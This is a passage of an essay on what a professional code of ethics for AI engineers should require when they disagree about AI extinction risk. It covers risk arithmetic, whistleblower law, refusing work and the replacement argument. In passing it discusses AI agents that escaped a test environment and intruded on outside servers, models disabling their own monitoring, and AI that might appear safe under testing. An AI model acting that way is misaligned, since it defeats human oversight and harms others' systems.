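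Even well-founded confidence can give way to a credible report. In Christensen's example, the odds against a particular lottery ticket may be a million to one, but if its owner checks the numbers and shouts "I won!", a friend should take that very seriously. Practitioners' warnings may likewise deserve some weight, even if sceptics might reply that the idea of AI killing everyone is too outlandish. The lottery report is credible, though, because people read lottery numbers reliably, and nobody has shown that they can forecast extinction that well.

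Elga's view also requires real opponents to change their beliefs less than it seems to. In his example, summarised on a philosopher's blog (McGlynn 2007), Ann and Beth stand at opposite ends of politics and disagree about abortion. Ann can admire Beth's intelligence and education and still not count her as a peer on this question. The two engineers are probably in a similar position. If one sees AI as a tool and the other sees it as an agent, they disagree about so much else that neither may trust the other's judgement here. The hopeful engineer can therefore keep the 0.01% estimate on Kelly's early view and perhaps on Elga's too.

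Unlike the two engineers, a society that drafts a code is an outsider to their disagreement and has to decide how far to trust each of them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five things that outsiders can look at when experts disagree: the arguments, how many other experts agree, credentials, the experts' interests, and their track records. For long-run AI risk, none of these settles much. The field disagrees about the arguments themselves. Both camps are large and include Turing Award winners and people with money at stake, and neither has a record of forecasting comparable events.

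The Stanford encyclopedia compares such cases to guessing which of two people is heavier. They almost certainly don't weigh the same, but if nobody can tell who weighs more, it makes sense to decide as if they did. A society that can't rank its worried and hopeful members has no good reason to ignore either group. The third premise therefore holds, though this debate doesn't determine how much weight each group should get.

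Some people go further and treat the disagreement as a danger sign. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI researchers with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, nearly all of whom would have agreed that a global nuclear war could be catastrophic. Experts who can't agree on how their own machines behave are working in an immature field. Immaturity is usually reassuring, since physicists who still argued about the nature of matter couldn't have built a bomb, but AI companies can train powerful systems without understanding how they work inside. That is a good reason for more testing and humility. It doesn't make the higher risk estimates more accurate, because an immature field can wrongly predict disaster as easily as it can wrongly predict safety.

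### A small weight on a large risk

Suppose a society is almost certain that the worried engineer is wrong. It gives the engineer's 20% estimate a weight of 1% and gives the other 99% to there being no risk. Its overall estimate of the risk is then 20% × 1%, which is 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Since extinction kills everyone, this is also each person's chance of dying that way.

For members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society, HSE sets the limit of what is tolerable at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these figures, people may run the risk in return for benefits, but those who create it must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE first published this framework in 1988 and still relies on it.

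If the 0.2% is spread evenly over ten years, the annual risk is 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. If it is spread over a century, the annual risk is 1 in 50,000, which is below the limit but still 20 times the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. The table shows how the result changes with the weight.

| Weight on the 20% estimate | Total risk | Annual risk over 10 years | Annual risk over 100 years |
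|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002% | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50 million |

If a society gives the worried engineer a 1 in 100 chance of being right, the risk exactly equals the limit when spread over 20 years. The society would therefore need a view on when the danger might come, as well as how large it is. To call the risk broadly acceptable over ten years, it would have to put the engineer's chance of being right below 1 in 20,000, which is very confident for a field this divided.

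The expert panel's forecasts lead to a similar result. If a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity has a 10% chance of happening by 2100, each person's risk of dying in it is about 1 in 7,500 a year. If the chance is 2%, the risk is about 1 in 37,000. The two forecasts therefore fall on opposite sides of the British limit, assuming the death toll is no higher than the forecasting question's minimum of a tenth of humanity.

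HSE would probably object to this use of its numbers. It calls them guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and says the limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. The average annual risk to the British public from gas in the late 1990s was about 1 in 1.5 million. Estimates like that come from counting actual deaths, but the 20% is a judgement. Navaie refuses to set any numerical target for AI for this reason. Aircraft designers can aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because they have data on how aircraft fail, but alignment researchers have no comparable data.

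The example also leaves out benefits. HSE notes that electricity kills some people every year but saves many more by powering lights, lifts and life-support machines. HSE puts the average person's risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year. If AI reduced that by 2%, it would prevent as many deaths in an average year as a 1 in 5,000 risk would cause. The hopeful engineer may expect far more than 2%. But HSE normally treats an activity whose risk is above its limit as unacceptable, whatever the benefits.

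The example also doesn't account for the scale of the loss. An annual risk of 1 in 5,000 could mean that accidents kill 1.6 million of the world's eight billion people every year, or that there is a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of everyone dying at once, leaving nobody to recover. HSE treats large accidents more strictly. It considers an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year, which happens to be the same as the ten-year figure for extinction. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for sites with major chemical hazards, HSE assumed that this limit falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises. Extending the rule from 50 deaths to eight billion would give a limit of 1 in 800 billion a year. But HSE designed the rule for chemical plants, and nobody could show that any powerful technology meets such a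 limit.

Delay has risks of its own. Besides postponing cures, it may let a more careless developer build the dangerous system first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Elon Musk has explained xAI's part in the race by saying that it would happen anyway. A competitor has an interest in believing this, but the calculation does need to include how much of the risk a clause would remove. If the risk is 0.2% and a ban binds only the members of one society while everyone else carries on, the ban may remove very little of it.

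The calculation justifies precautions that impose little burden, but not a ban, because even someone who is 99% sure the worried engineer is wrong may be left with a risk that a safety regulator would want to reduce.

### Forecasts without a track record

The main objection to any such calculation is that the 20% has no basis. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* found more disagreement about severity for risks such as misaligned AI, which have no historical rates to calibrate a guess. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) calls it irresponsible to predict confidently that AI will soon kill everyone. Many such predictions assume that an AI could keep redesigning itself to become ever more capable. Klainerman doubts this and compares the idea with the attempt to make life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy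 years, biologists can make some of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another.

This argument counts against only one route to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes several others, including deliberate misuse, failures inside organisations, and companies rushing to deploy systems before their rivals do. It also gives the sceptic a better argument. In one of its illustrative sequences, a dangerous process has to affect the real world, spread, defeat attempts to stop it, become a catastrophe for civilisation, outlast efforts to recover, and end in extinction or something equally permanent. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the rest.

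Small disagreements about the steps can produce very different overall probabilities. If each of six steps had a 76% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 20%. At 22% a step, it would be about 0.01%. So the two engineers could differ by less than a factor of four on each step and by a factor of about 2,000 overall. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, and they warn against multiplying the steps' probabilities together, since some steps may happen at once and there is more than one route. But the arithmetic suggests that the engineers would learn more from comparing their estimates for each step than their overall estimates.

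The lack of a track record also counts against confident reassurance. HSE's policy is to take precautions when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely, and the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. A good reason can be similarity to a known danger, or a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm would occur, with peer review where necessary.

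Long-run AI risk clearly meets the second condition. Whether it meets the first depends on how good the explanations are, so engineers who are worried about it have to describe a mechanism that informed critics can examine, not just cite a number from a survey.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

In a world of eight billion people, a 0.2% chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of 16 million lives. HSE's withdrawn guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that value, eliminating the risk would be worth about £26 trillion, and reducing it by a thousandth would be worth about £26 billion.

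If somebody invented a story in which a new kind of spreadsheet ends the world, a cautious drafter might give it a 1 in 500 million chance of being true. The expected loss would be 16 lives, so by the same method it would be worth £26 million to prevent. People could keep a profession busy indefinitely by inventing more such stories. HSE objects more mildly that decisions based on worst cases tend to overestimate risks, alarm people unduly and cost more than they are worth.

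One reply is that the worried engineer's case doesn't depend on a tiny probability. Even after the society divides the estimate by 100, the risk is high enough for a regulator to act on, whereas the spreadsheet's risk is far below the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. The spreadsheet also doesn't meet the requirement of a good reason, because no informed person has explained how it would kill anyone.

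A code that uses expected harm should therefore let members ignore scenarios with no credible mechanism. But HSE also believes that society rejects some risks, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. Some practitioners will put extinction in that category. Their argument then no longer rests on expected harm, and the 20% matters much less to it than whether extinction is possible at all.

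### Who gains from alarm and from reassurance

Clifford's shipowner had a motive for his optimism, since he would make money if the ship sailed and lose very little if it sank. An AI company that dismisses talk of catastrophe has a similar motive. But Klainerman finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who are among the most aggressive developers of AI, signed the 2023 warning about extinction. A company can also benefit from raising alarm, as advertising or as an argument for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

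Because interests bias estimates in both directions, a society can't correct for them by moving every estimate the same way. It can give more weight to people who lose something by speaking. Klainerman mentions Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and publicly accused former employers of racing towards self-improving AI at the risk of human extinction. The accusation is unlikely to have been meant as advertising, so it is evidence of sincerity, but as the shipowner example shows, a sincere person can still be wrong.

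Another check is to ask people who have less at stake. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts how likely a smaller disaster was by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, against 62% for the experts. Most superforecasters presumably don't earn their living from AI, so self-interest is unlikely to explain why the experts expect serious accidents. This is little evidence about extinction risk, which has generally worried superforecasters much less than specialists.

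Navaie's proposed code would require researchers to disclose any conflict of interest, even in exploratory work. In more consequential work, they would also have to say what access they had that an independent team would lack. A professional code could extend this duty to public statements about risk. An engineer who tells a newspaper that the danger is 20%, or that it is nonsense, would have to mention any shares in an AI company and any unpublished results behind the claim. Readers would then have a reason to ask how far to discount the opinion, though they still wouldn't know the answer.

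### Who decides what risk the public bears

Another objection is that practitioners have no right to settle the matter, however well they estimate the risk. A similar complaint led to the British limits. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and argued that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. The limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people also has a political origin. It is based on the risk from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament discussed and ministers judged just tolerable after improvements.

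The Open University's teaching material on risk divides the work in the same way. Scientists measure risks and explain the uncertainties, and society as a whole decides what is acceptable, with no group in a privileged position. On this view, neither worried engineers nor hopeful ones can decide for the public whether to forbid advanced AI or accept its risks. But in practice, a code that doesn't address the risk leaves that decision to the companies.

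Polls don't yet show how much risk from AI people would accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone who agrees could still welcome advanced AI at a 1% risk of extinction, or reject it at 0.01%. Extinction would also kill people in every country, and American voters can't consent to that risk for anyone else.

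This objection limits what a code may do, but it also supports a duty to inform. People can't decide whether to accept a risk that nobody has described to them, so a code could require members to tell the public and its representatives what they know about long-run risk, including how widely practitioners disagree and what evidence would reduce the disagreement. Optimistic engineers would have no obvious reason to refuse, since an accurate account would include the reasons for optimism.

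### Clauses that endorse a forecast and clauses that respond to evidence

If a professional society accepts that it must give the worried engineer's estimate some weight, it could write that estimate into its code or use it to decide what members should look for.

| Possible clause | What a member has to accept | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Members recognise that AI may well cause human extinction | A forecast | Always, though it requires no action |
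| Members must not train systems more capable than today's | That the risk outweighs the benefits | Immediately |
| Members must stop and report if a test shows that a model can disable its own monitoring | That such a result would be serious | When the test shows it |
| Members who claim that a system is safe must say what evidence would change their minds | That other people rely on such claims | When a member makes the claim |

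The first two clauses commit the society to a forecast, so it would have to rewrite them if the forecast changed. Both engineers could sign the third and fourth clauses, which include no forecast, much as they could accept a rule against releasing a model that has failed a test.

Evidence-triggered clauses may suit this disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments that leading optimists and pessimists about AI made on a popular podcast, and concluded that the two sides differ mainly over causes and forecasts, not over morals. People who disagree about causes can often name a result that would surprise them, though it is less certain that the result would change their minds. An earlier project brought small groups of opposing experts together for months, and their views hardly converged. An evidence-triggered clause doesn't need them to converge. Members only have to agree on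 what they will do if the result appears, before either side knows which of them the evidence will favour.

A usable version of "stop and report if a test shows X" would specify the test, what members must stop doing, and who outside the project receives the report. It would also say what has to happen before work resumes, for example that a separate team repeats the test and finds the problem gone. Navaie's code adds the useful idea that requirements should increase as more depends on a claim. A researcher exploring an early hypothesis only has to label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts, while someone whose claim would justify releasing a system has to meet every requirement, including independent verification.

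Beliefs about catastrophe affect these clauses mainly through the choice of X. A society of only hopeful engineers might never think of testing whether a model can disable its monitoring, just as the shipowner preferred not to think about the builders. HSE warns that any list of hazards may be incomplete, so it consults people from many disciplines and exposes its thinking to other views early. An AI society could let any member propose a hazard and require a test if the member can explain a plausible mechanism. The worried engineer's belief would then be a reason to look for a danger, but the decision to stop would depend only on the test results.

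That gives worried practitioners real influence without letting them dictate the result, but it has a weakness that the shipowner's survey did not, because an advanced AI, unlike a rotten hull, might try to look safe when it isn't. Navaie adds that no finite set of tests can establish that such an open-ended system is safe. Passing the tests therefore justifies only a limited claim, and a good clause would require members to state its limits.

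HSE has a stricter method for hazards that nobody can rule out. If a chemical might cause cancer, a regulator can assume that it does and control it accordingly. An equivalent clause would have members treat a model as able to escape human control until someone had good evidence that it couldn't. Both engineers could probably agree to easy controls, such as limiting the model's access to the internet. But the hopeful engineer would want to know how likely the danger is before agreeing to a demanding one, such as not building the model. Whoever writes the code would then have to rely on a forecast of the risk.

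## What a code should ask of a practitioner who thinks the work may be catastrophic

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On September 8, 2026, he resigned and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, but he stayed in his job.

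According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not call it fake. He said they see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with 12 of the 22 current and former AI lab employees it had recorded. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, likened the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk (SMARTmania). Jeffrey Ladish had left Anthropic because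 he thought AI development needed real government oversight. The interviewees are not a representative sample, but they show that people with similar fears can make opposite decisions.

A code could require practitioners who think their work may be catastrophic to disclose their estimates, warn the public, refuse the work, or stay and reduce the risk. Its drafters would have to decide whether each duty depends on what the person believes or on what a reasonable practitioner would conclude from the same evidence. If the duty to refuse the work depended on belief, an engineer who had thought hard about catastrophe and become worried would violate the code by staying in the job, while a colleague who did the same work but had never considered the question would not.

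### Disclosing an estimate

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If Coxon and Marks are right, the public hears a more reassuring account than insiders give each other.

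A duty to disclose has to depend on personal belief, because the belief is what the person discloses. But a rule that every member must publish a probability of catastrophe would work badly, because employers could use the estimates to screen applicants and many practitioners have no considered estimate.

A narrower duty seems better. Members would not have to volunteer an estimate, but if they spoke publicly about the risk, they could not give an impression they privately believed was false. An executive who put the risk at 20% could not tell a parliament that it was fanciful, and one who put it at 0.01% could not exaggerate it to impress investors. A professional society would struggle to prove a breach without emails or testimony from colleagues that contradicted the public statement, so compliance would depend mostly on members' consciences.

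What a reasonable practitioner would do still matters for how members disclose their views on risk. International Business Times reports that Hubinger considers the extinction risk from present chatbots low but fears a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. Someone who had seen only his 10% figure could easily think it referred to the current version of Claude. A member who gives a number should therefore say which systems and what period it covers, and give the reasons for it.

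### Warning the public

Coxon's post had 153 million views in its first 36 hours, according to Common Dreams. After that, another engineer with the same general fear would add little by repeating it, and it would be odd to discipline an engineer for not doing so. A duty to warn makes more sense for information that outsiders lack, such as a dangerous test result or an undisclosed incident at the company.

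The duty should depend on what a reasonable practitioner would conclude. If it depended on personal belief, a very alarmed engineer could be required to leak information often, while a complacent one would never have to report anything. Concrete evidence also appeals to people who reject Coxon's forecast. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), security experts say the incidents already on record justify tighter oversight, not panic.

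Members can't carry out a duty to warn if their contracts forbid it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It called on companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous reporting process, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail.

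The signers also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the letter to argue for a law designed around the AI industry.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

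The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate, and Korbak was its main technical contact there. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was actually fired because he had warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. Wang wrote that remaining staff would conclude they could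 be next.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm but did not say what else happened, and "mishandling" information could mean anything from a careless email to a serious leak. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, grants that a company can have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence, but reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers.

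A code could still make such disputes rarer. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed. The code could require managers who belong to a professional society to put those rules in writing, and to give written reasons whenever they dismiss someone who has recently raised a safety concern. Neither duty would stop a company from firing a person who really had leaked its secrets.

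### What the law protects

California and the EU now protect some AI whistleblowers, while the main American federal proposal is still a bill.

| | California | European Union | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending in November 2026 |
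| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Breaches of the AI Act | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond to a specific danger |
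| Belief required | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Reasonable belief |

All three use a standard of reasonableness, so sincere fear is not enough. An engineer who reports that a company ignored a failed containment test has a much stronger claim to protection than one who reports a 20% chance of catastrophe.

The gaps are large. California's Act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. A pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably not count as a covered employee. The EU directive is broader and sometimes protects people who go public, for instance when official channels have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it covers only breaches of law, so an employee would have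 to argue that the company had neglected a legal duty, such as the AI Act's requirement that developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce systemic risks.

The federal bill would cover dangers that are not yet illegal, addressing the complaint in the 2024 letter. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

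Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove the real reason. California's Act helps because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

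### Refusing the work

Coxon asked other laboratory researchers to imagine starting a reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards, on a superintelligent system whose mind they did not rigorously understand. He also suggested that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). A government or a group of companies could impose such a ban, but an individual engineer can only decline to start the run.

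A right to decline can depend on sincere belief, because the main burden on the employer is finding someone else. A duty to decline needs a stricter test, because a professional society could punish members who breached that duty. At least half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or less, so a society could not credibly claim that every reasonable practitioner would refuse to train more capable models. It could more easily claim that every reasonable practitioner would stop training a model that had just disabled its own monitoring.

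An engineer may feel bound by conscience to refuse work that the code permits. ACM's code already leaves that decision to the member's ethical judgement, but it offers no help to a member who loses a job for refusing.

### A conscience clause in an AI company

Medicine has rules that let staff decline certain procedures on moral grounds, and an AI company could adopt similar ones. Suppose an engineer objects to a particular training run. She tells a designated person outside her chain of command which task she won't do and why she thinks it wrong, but she doesn't have to prove her forecast. The company then has, say, two weeks to move her to other work at the same pay. She hands over her notes properly, and she can't walk out while she is containing an incident. Her shares continue to vest. Otherwise the clause would be worth little, since refusing could cost her more than several years'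 salary.

This would suit an engineer at a large company who objects to one project. It would help someone like Coxon much less, because his whole speciality was making models more capable, unless the company offered retraining or generous exit terms. A start-up with eight employees may have no other work to offer.

The public gains little directly from a refusal, because the company can give the run to somebody else. It would gain more if the company had to tell its board and outside evaluators how many people had refused. Three refusals in a team of 400 might reflect unusual personal views, whereas 60 would be a reason to review the project.

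Employees could abuse the clause to escape dull work, though offering objectors equivalent work instead of better work would discourage this. They could also organise a mass refusal to win an unrelated dispute, which would be harder if each person had to explain their own objection.

 

Employers could abuse the clause too. A manager could ask candidates about their moral objections and hire only those with none. A company could honour every refusal until nobody on its most dangerous project was worried about it. To guard against both, a code could forbid the interview question and require people from outside the team to review the project's safety.

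### "If I leave, someone less careful takes my place"

Many worried engineers would not use a right to refuse even if they had one. Anthropic's staff understand the risks, Coxon wrote, but they believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology themselves. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries this part of his thread. For one employee, the argument runs as follows:

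1. If I leave, the company will fill my post and the work will continue.
2. My replacement will be less careful than I am.
3. The risk will therefore be higher if I leave.
4. I should do whatever keeps the risk lowest.
5. I should therefore stay.

Whether leaving would raise the risk depends on the job. Suppose an engineer's work adds *a* units of risk compared with leaving the post empty, and a less careful replacement would add *a* + *c*. If the company has probability *q* of finding such a replacement, leaving adds *q*(*a* + *c*) on average and staying adds *a*. Staying is therefore safer only if *q* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *c*).

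For someone whose main job is to make models more capable, *a* may be large and *c* small. With *a* = 10 and *c* = 1, the engineer would have to be more than 91% sure of being replaced. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 10, which might describe someone who supervises a risky process very carefully, the threshold would be 9%. Coxon's job was probably closer to the first case. If Nanda is right that his work reduces the risk, his *a* is negative, and he has a reason to stay whether or not anyone would replace him.

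Some people reject the idea that an engineer should simply do whatever keeps the risk lowest. In a 1973 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams argued that it isn't obvious George should accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

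Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that people take part in someone else's wrong only by contributing causally to it. A researcher who trains a dangerous model plausibly meets that condition even if a colleague would otherwise have trained it, because the researcher's work went into the model. Still, ordinary judgements give some support to the argument that being replaceable reduces responsibility. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, found that people hold someone more responsible for an outcome when that person would have been harder to replace.

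That finding concerns how people assign blame, and they may be too lenient. The excuse is also far too broad, since an engineer who hid a failed test could say that any replacement would have hidden it too. MacAskill (2014) examined replaceability in career choice but considered only what people have most altruistic reason to do, setting aside what they are obliged to do. A professional society could draw a similar line by accepting the argument as a reason to keep a job, but never as a defence for breaking the shared baseline.

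A company may easily replace one engineer, but not hundreds at once. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading laboratories. If they all left in the same month, the laboratories would have trouble finding enough people with the same skills. But a signer who decides alone will assume that the others are staying. A code could help them act together, as it could help engineers refuse to skip a test, though engineers who are hopeful about AI would still be free to take the vacant jobs.

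Companies reason the same way. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto describes xAI as founded to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. Each founder feared a less trustworthy rival and, by starting a company, added another competitor for the others to fear.

It has become harder to assume that those rivals would never slow down. On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. Agreeing in a post doesn't commit them to anything, so this is weak evidence that they would slow down. Irving considers even Amodei's proposal too little. He thinks the companies exaggerate the extent to which they face a pure coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally.

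The replacement argument is therefore fairly good for people who make systems safer, though they hardly need it to justify their work, and much weaker for people who make systems more capable.

### Staying to reduce the risk

A professional society could not reasonably require a member to keep a job, but it could set conditions for members who justify staying by the good they do there. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he believes the benefits do not currently justify anyone, including Anthropic, in developing superintelligence. He joined Anthropic anyway in late 2025, to help design Claude's character.

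In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith argues that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He says his decision to work there doesn't depend on this, because a person can do good inside a harmful organisation. He considers several objections, including that the job might restrict what he says, distort what he believes, or signal more approval of the company than he feels. Before starting, he agreed with Anthropic that it would need to approve only his writing about his work there. He may write freely about everything else as long as he speaks for himself, and he would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave.

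Carlsmith was less strict about money. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader asked why someone who might advise against further training should own shares that would lose value if he did. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but he would accept the equity for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security. Another Anthropic employee said the value of the shares hardly affected decisions at work. A commenter answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them.

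Commenters also asked Carlsmith what would make it right for Anthropic to drop out of the race. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, had partly answered a similar question. He said he would not want to take part if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would first ask what a pause could achieve.

A code could require members who stay to reduce the risk to write down in advance the conditions under which they would leave, and to show them to a colleague outside the company. Otherwise an engineer can always decide that the next warning sign is not bad enough. The conditions would come from the engineer's own beliefs, but the claim to be reducing the risk should meet the standard of a reasonable practitioner. An engineer who has made that claim for three years should be able to name a decision that went differently because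 they stayed.

People can lose that influence even if they stay. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but when the team's co-leader Jan Leike left in 2024, he said the team had been "struggling for compute". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left the company, including two it had reportedly fired. OpenAI then closed the team and spread its work across other groups. Those who left could argue that staying had achieved too little, though colleagues who remained could reply that the departures made the team easier to close.

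### The engineer who wants to skip a test

The hopeful engineer can face the same conflict in reverse. Suppose she believes that a new medical system will save 1,000 lives a day, and that a final safety test will delay it by a week. She would then expect the delay to lead to 7,000 deaths. If she thinks there is a 1 in 10 million chance that the test will prevent the death of all eight billion people on Earth, it saves 800 lives on average, so she concludes that she should skip it. A colleague who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 expects the test to save 80,000 lives and would insist on running it.

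Both are sincere and have done the arithmetic correctly. A code that let members act on their own estimates would have to let her skip the test. This is a strong reason to judge safety steps by what a reasonable practitioner would do.

A conscience clause should not help the hopeful engineer either. A worried engineer who refuses a training run withdraws only their own labour and leaves the company free to continue, but the hopeful engineer would be removing a protection from people who never agreed to lose it. She could fairly reply that the patients never agreed to wait, and a code should let her press their case, perhaps by asking for a waiver from someone with no stake in the release. That person would record the reasons, limit the system to patients who have no other treatment, and make sure the test goes ahead in the meantime.

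An engineer who skips a test and records it as passed has broken the code, even if the system works perfectly. So has a worried engineer who records a passed test as failed in order to keep a model off the market for another month.

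## How other divided professions wrote their codes

Several professions have had to work out what they could ask of all their members despite disagreement or uncertainty among them. Doctors disagree about abortion, and physicists disagreed about the atomic bomb while they were building it. In the 1970s, biologists couldn't tell whether combining genes from different species might start an epidemic, and a decade later computer scientists argued over whether software could run a defense against nuclear missiles.

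### What medicine dropped from its oath

The Hippocratic Oath, which Greek physicians wrote around 400 BC, includes promises not to give anyone a deadly drug, even on request, or give a woman a pessary that causes abortion. It also forbids having sex with patients and revealing their secrets. People have long edited the oath to suit their beliefs. *Is the Writing on the Wall for Current Medical Oaths?* (Gamble, Holler and colleagues, 2019) describes a medieval Latin version that invoked the Trinity and tightened the ban on abortion.

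North American medical schools later edited the Hippocratic Oath in the other direction. Only 19% of the schools that answered a 1928 survey administered an oath, compared with 98% in 1993. As oaths spread, most schools dropped mention of the acts that divide doctors. The table shows how often schools kept four elements of the ancient text. The 1993 figures come from Gamble and colleagues. The 2000 figures come from a study by Audiey Kao and Kayhan Parsi, as reported in American Medical News' *Only 1 medical school uses classic version of Hippocratic Oath* (2006), and the 2014–15 figures come from BioEdge's *Promises to keep*.

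| Element of the oath | 1993 | 2000 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids or limits abortion | 7.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Forbids euthanasia or assisted suicide | 14% | 18% | 2% |
| Forbids sexual misconduct | 3.4% | 3% | 2% |
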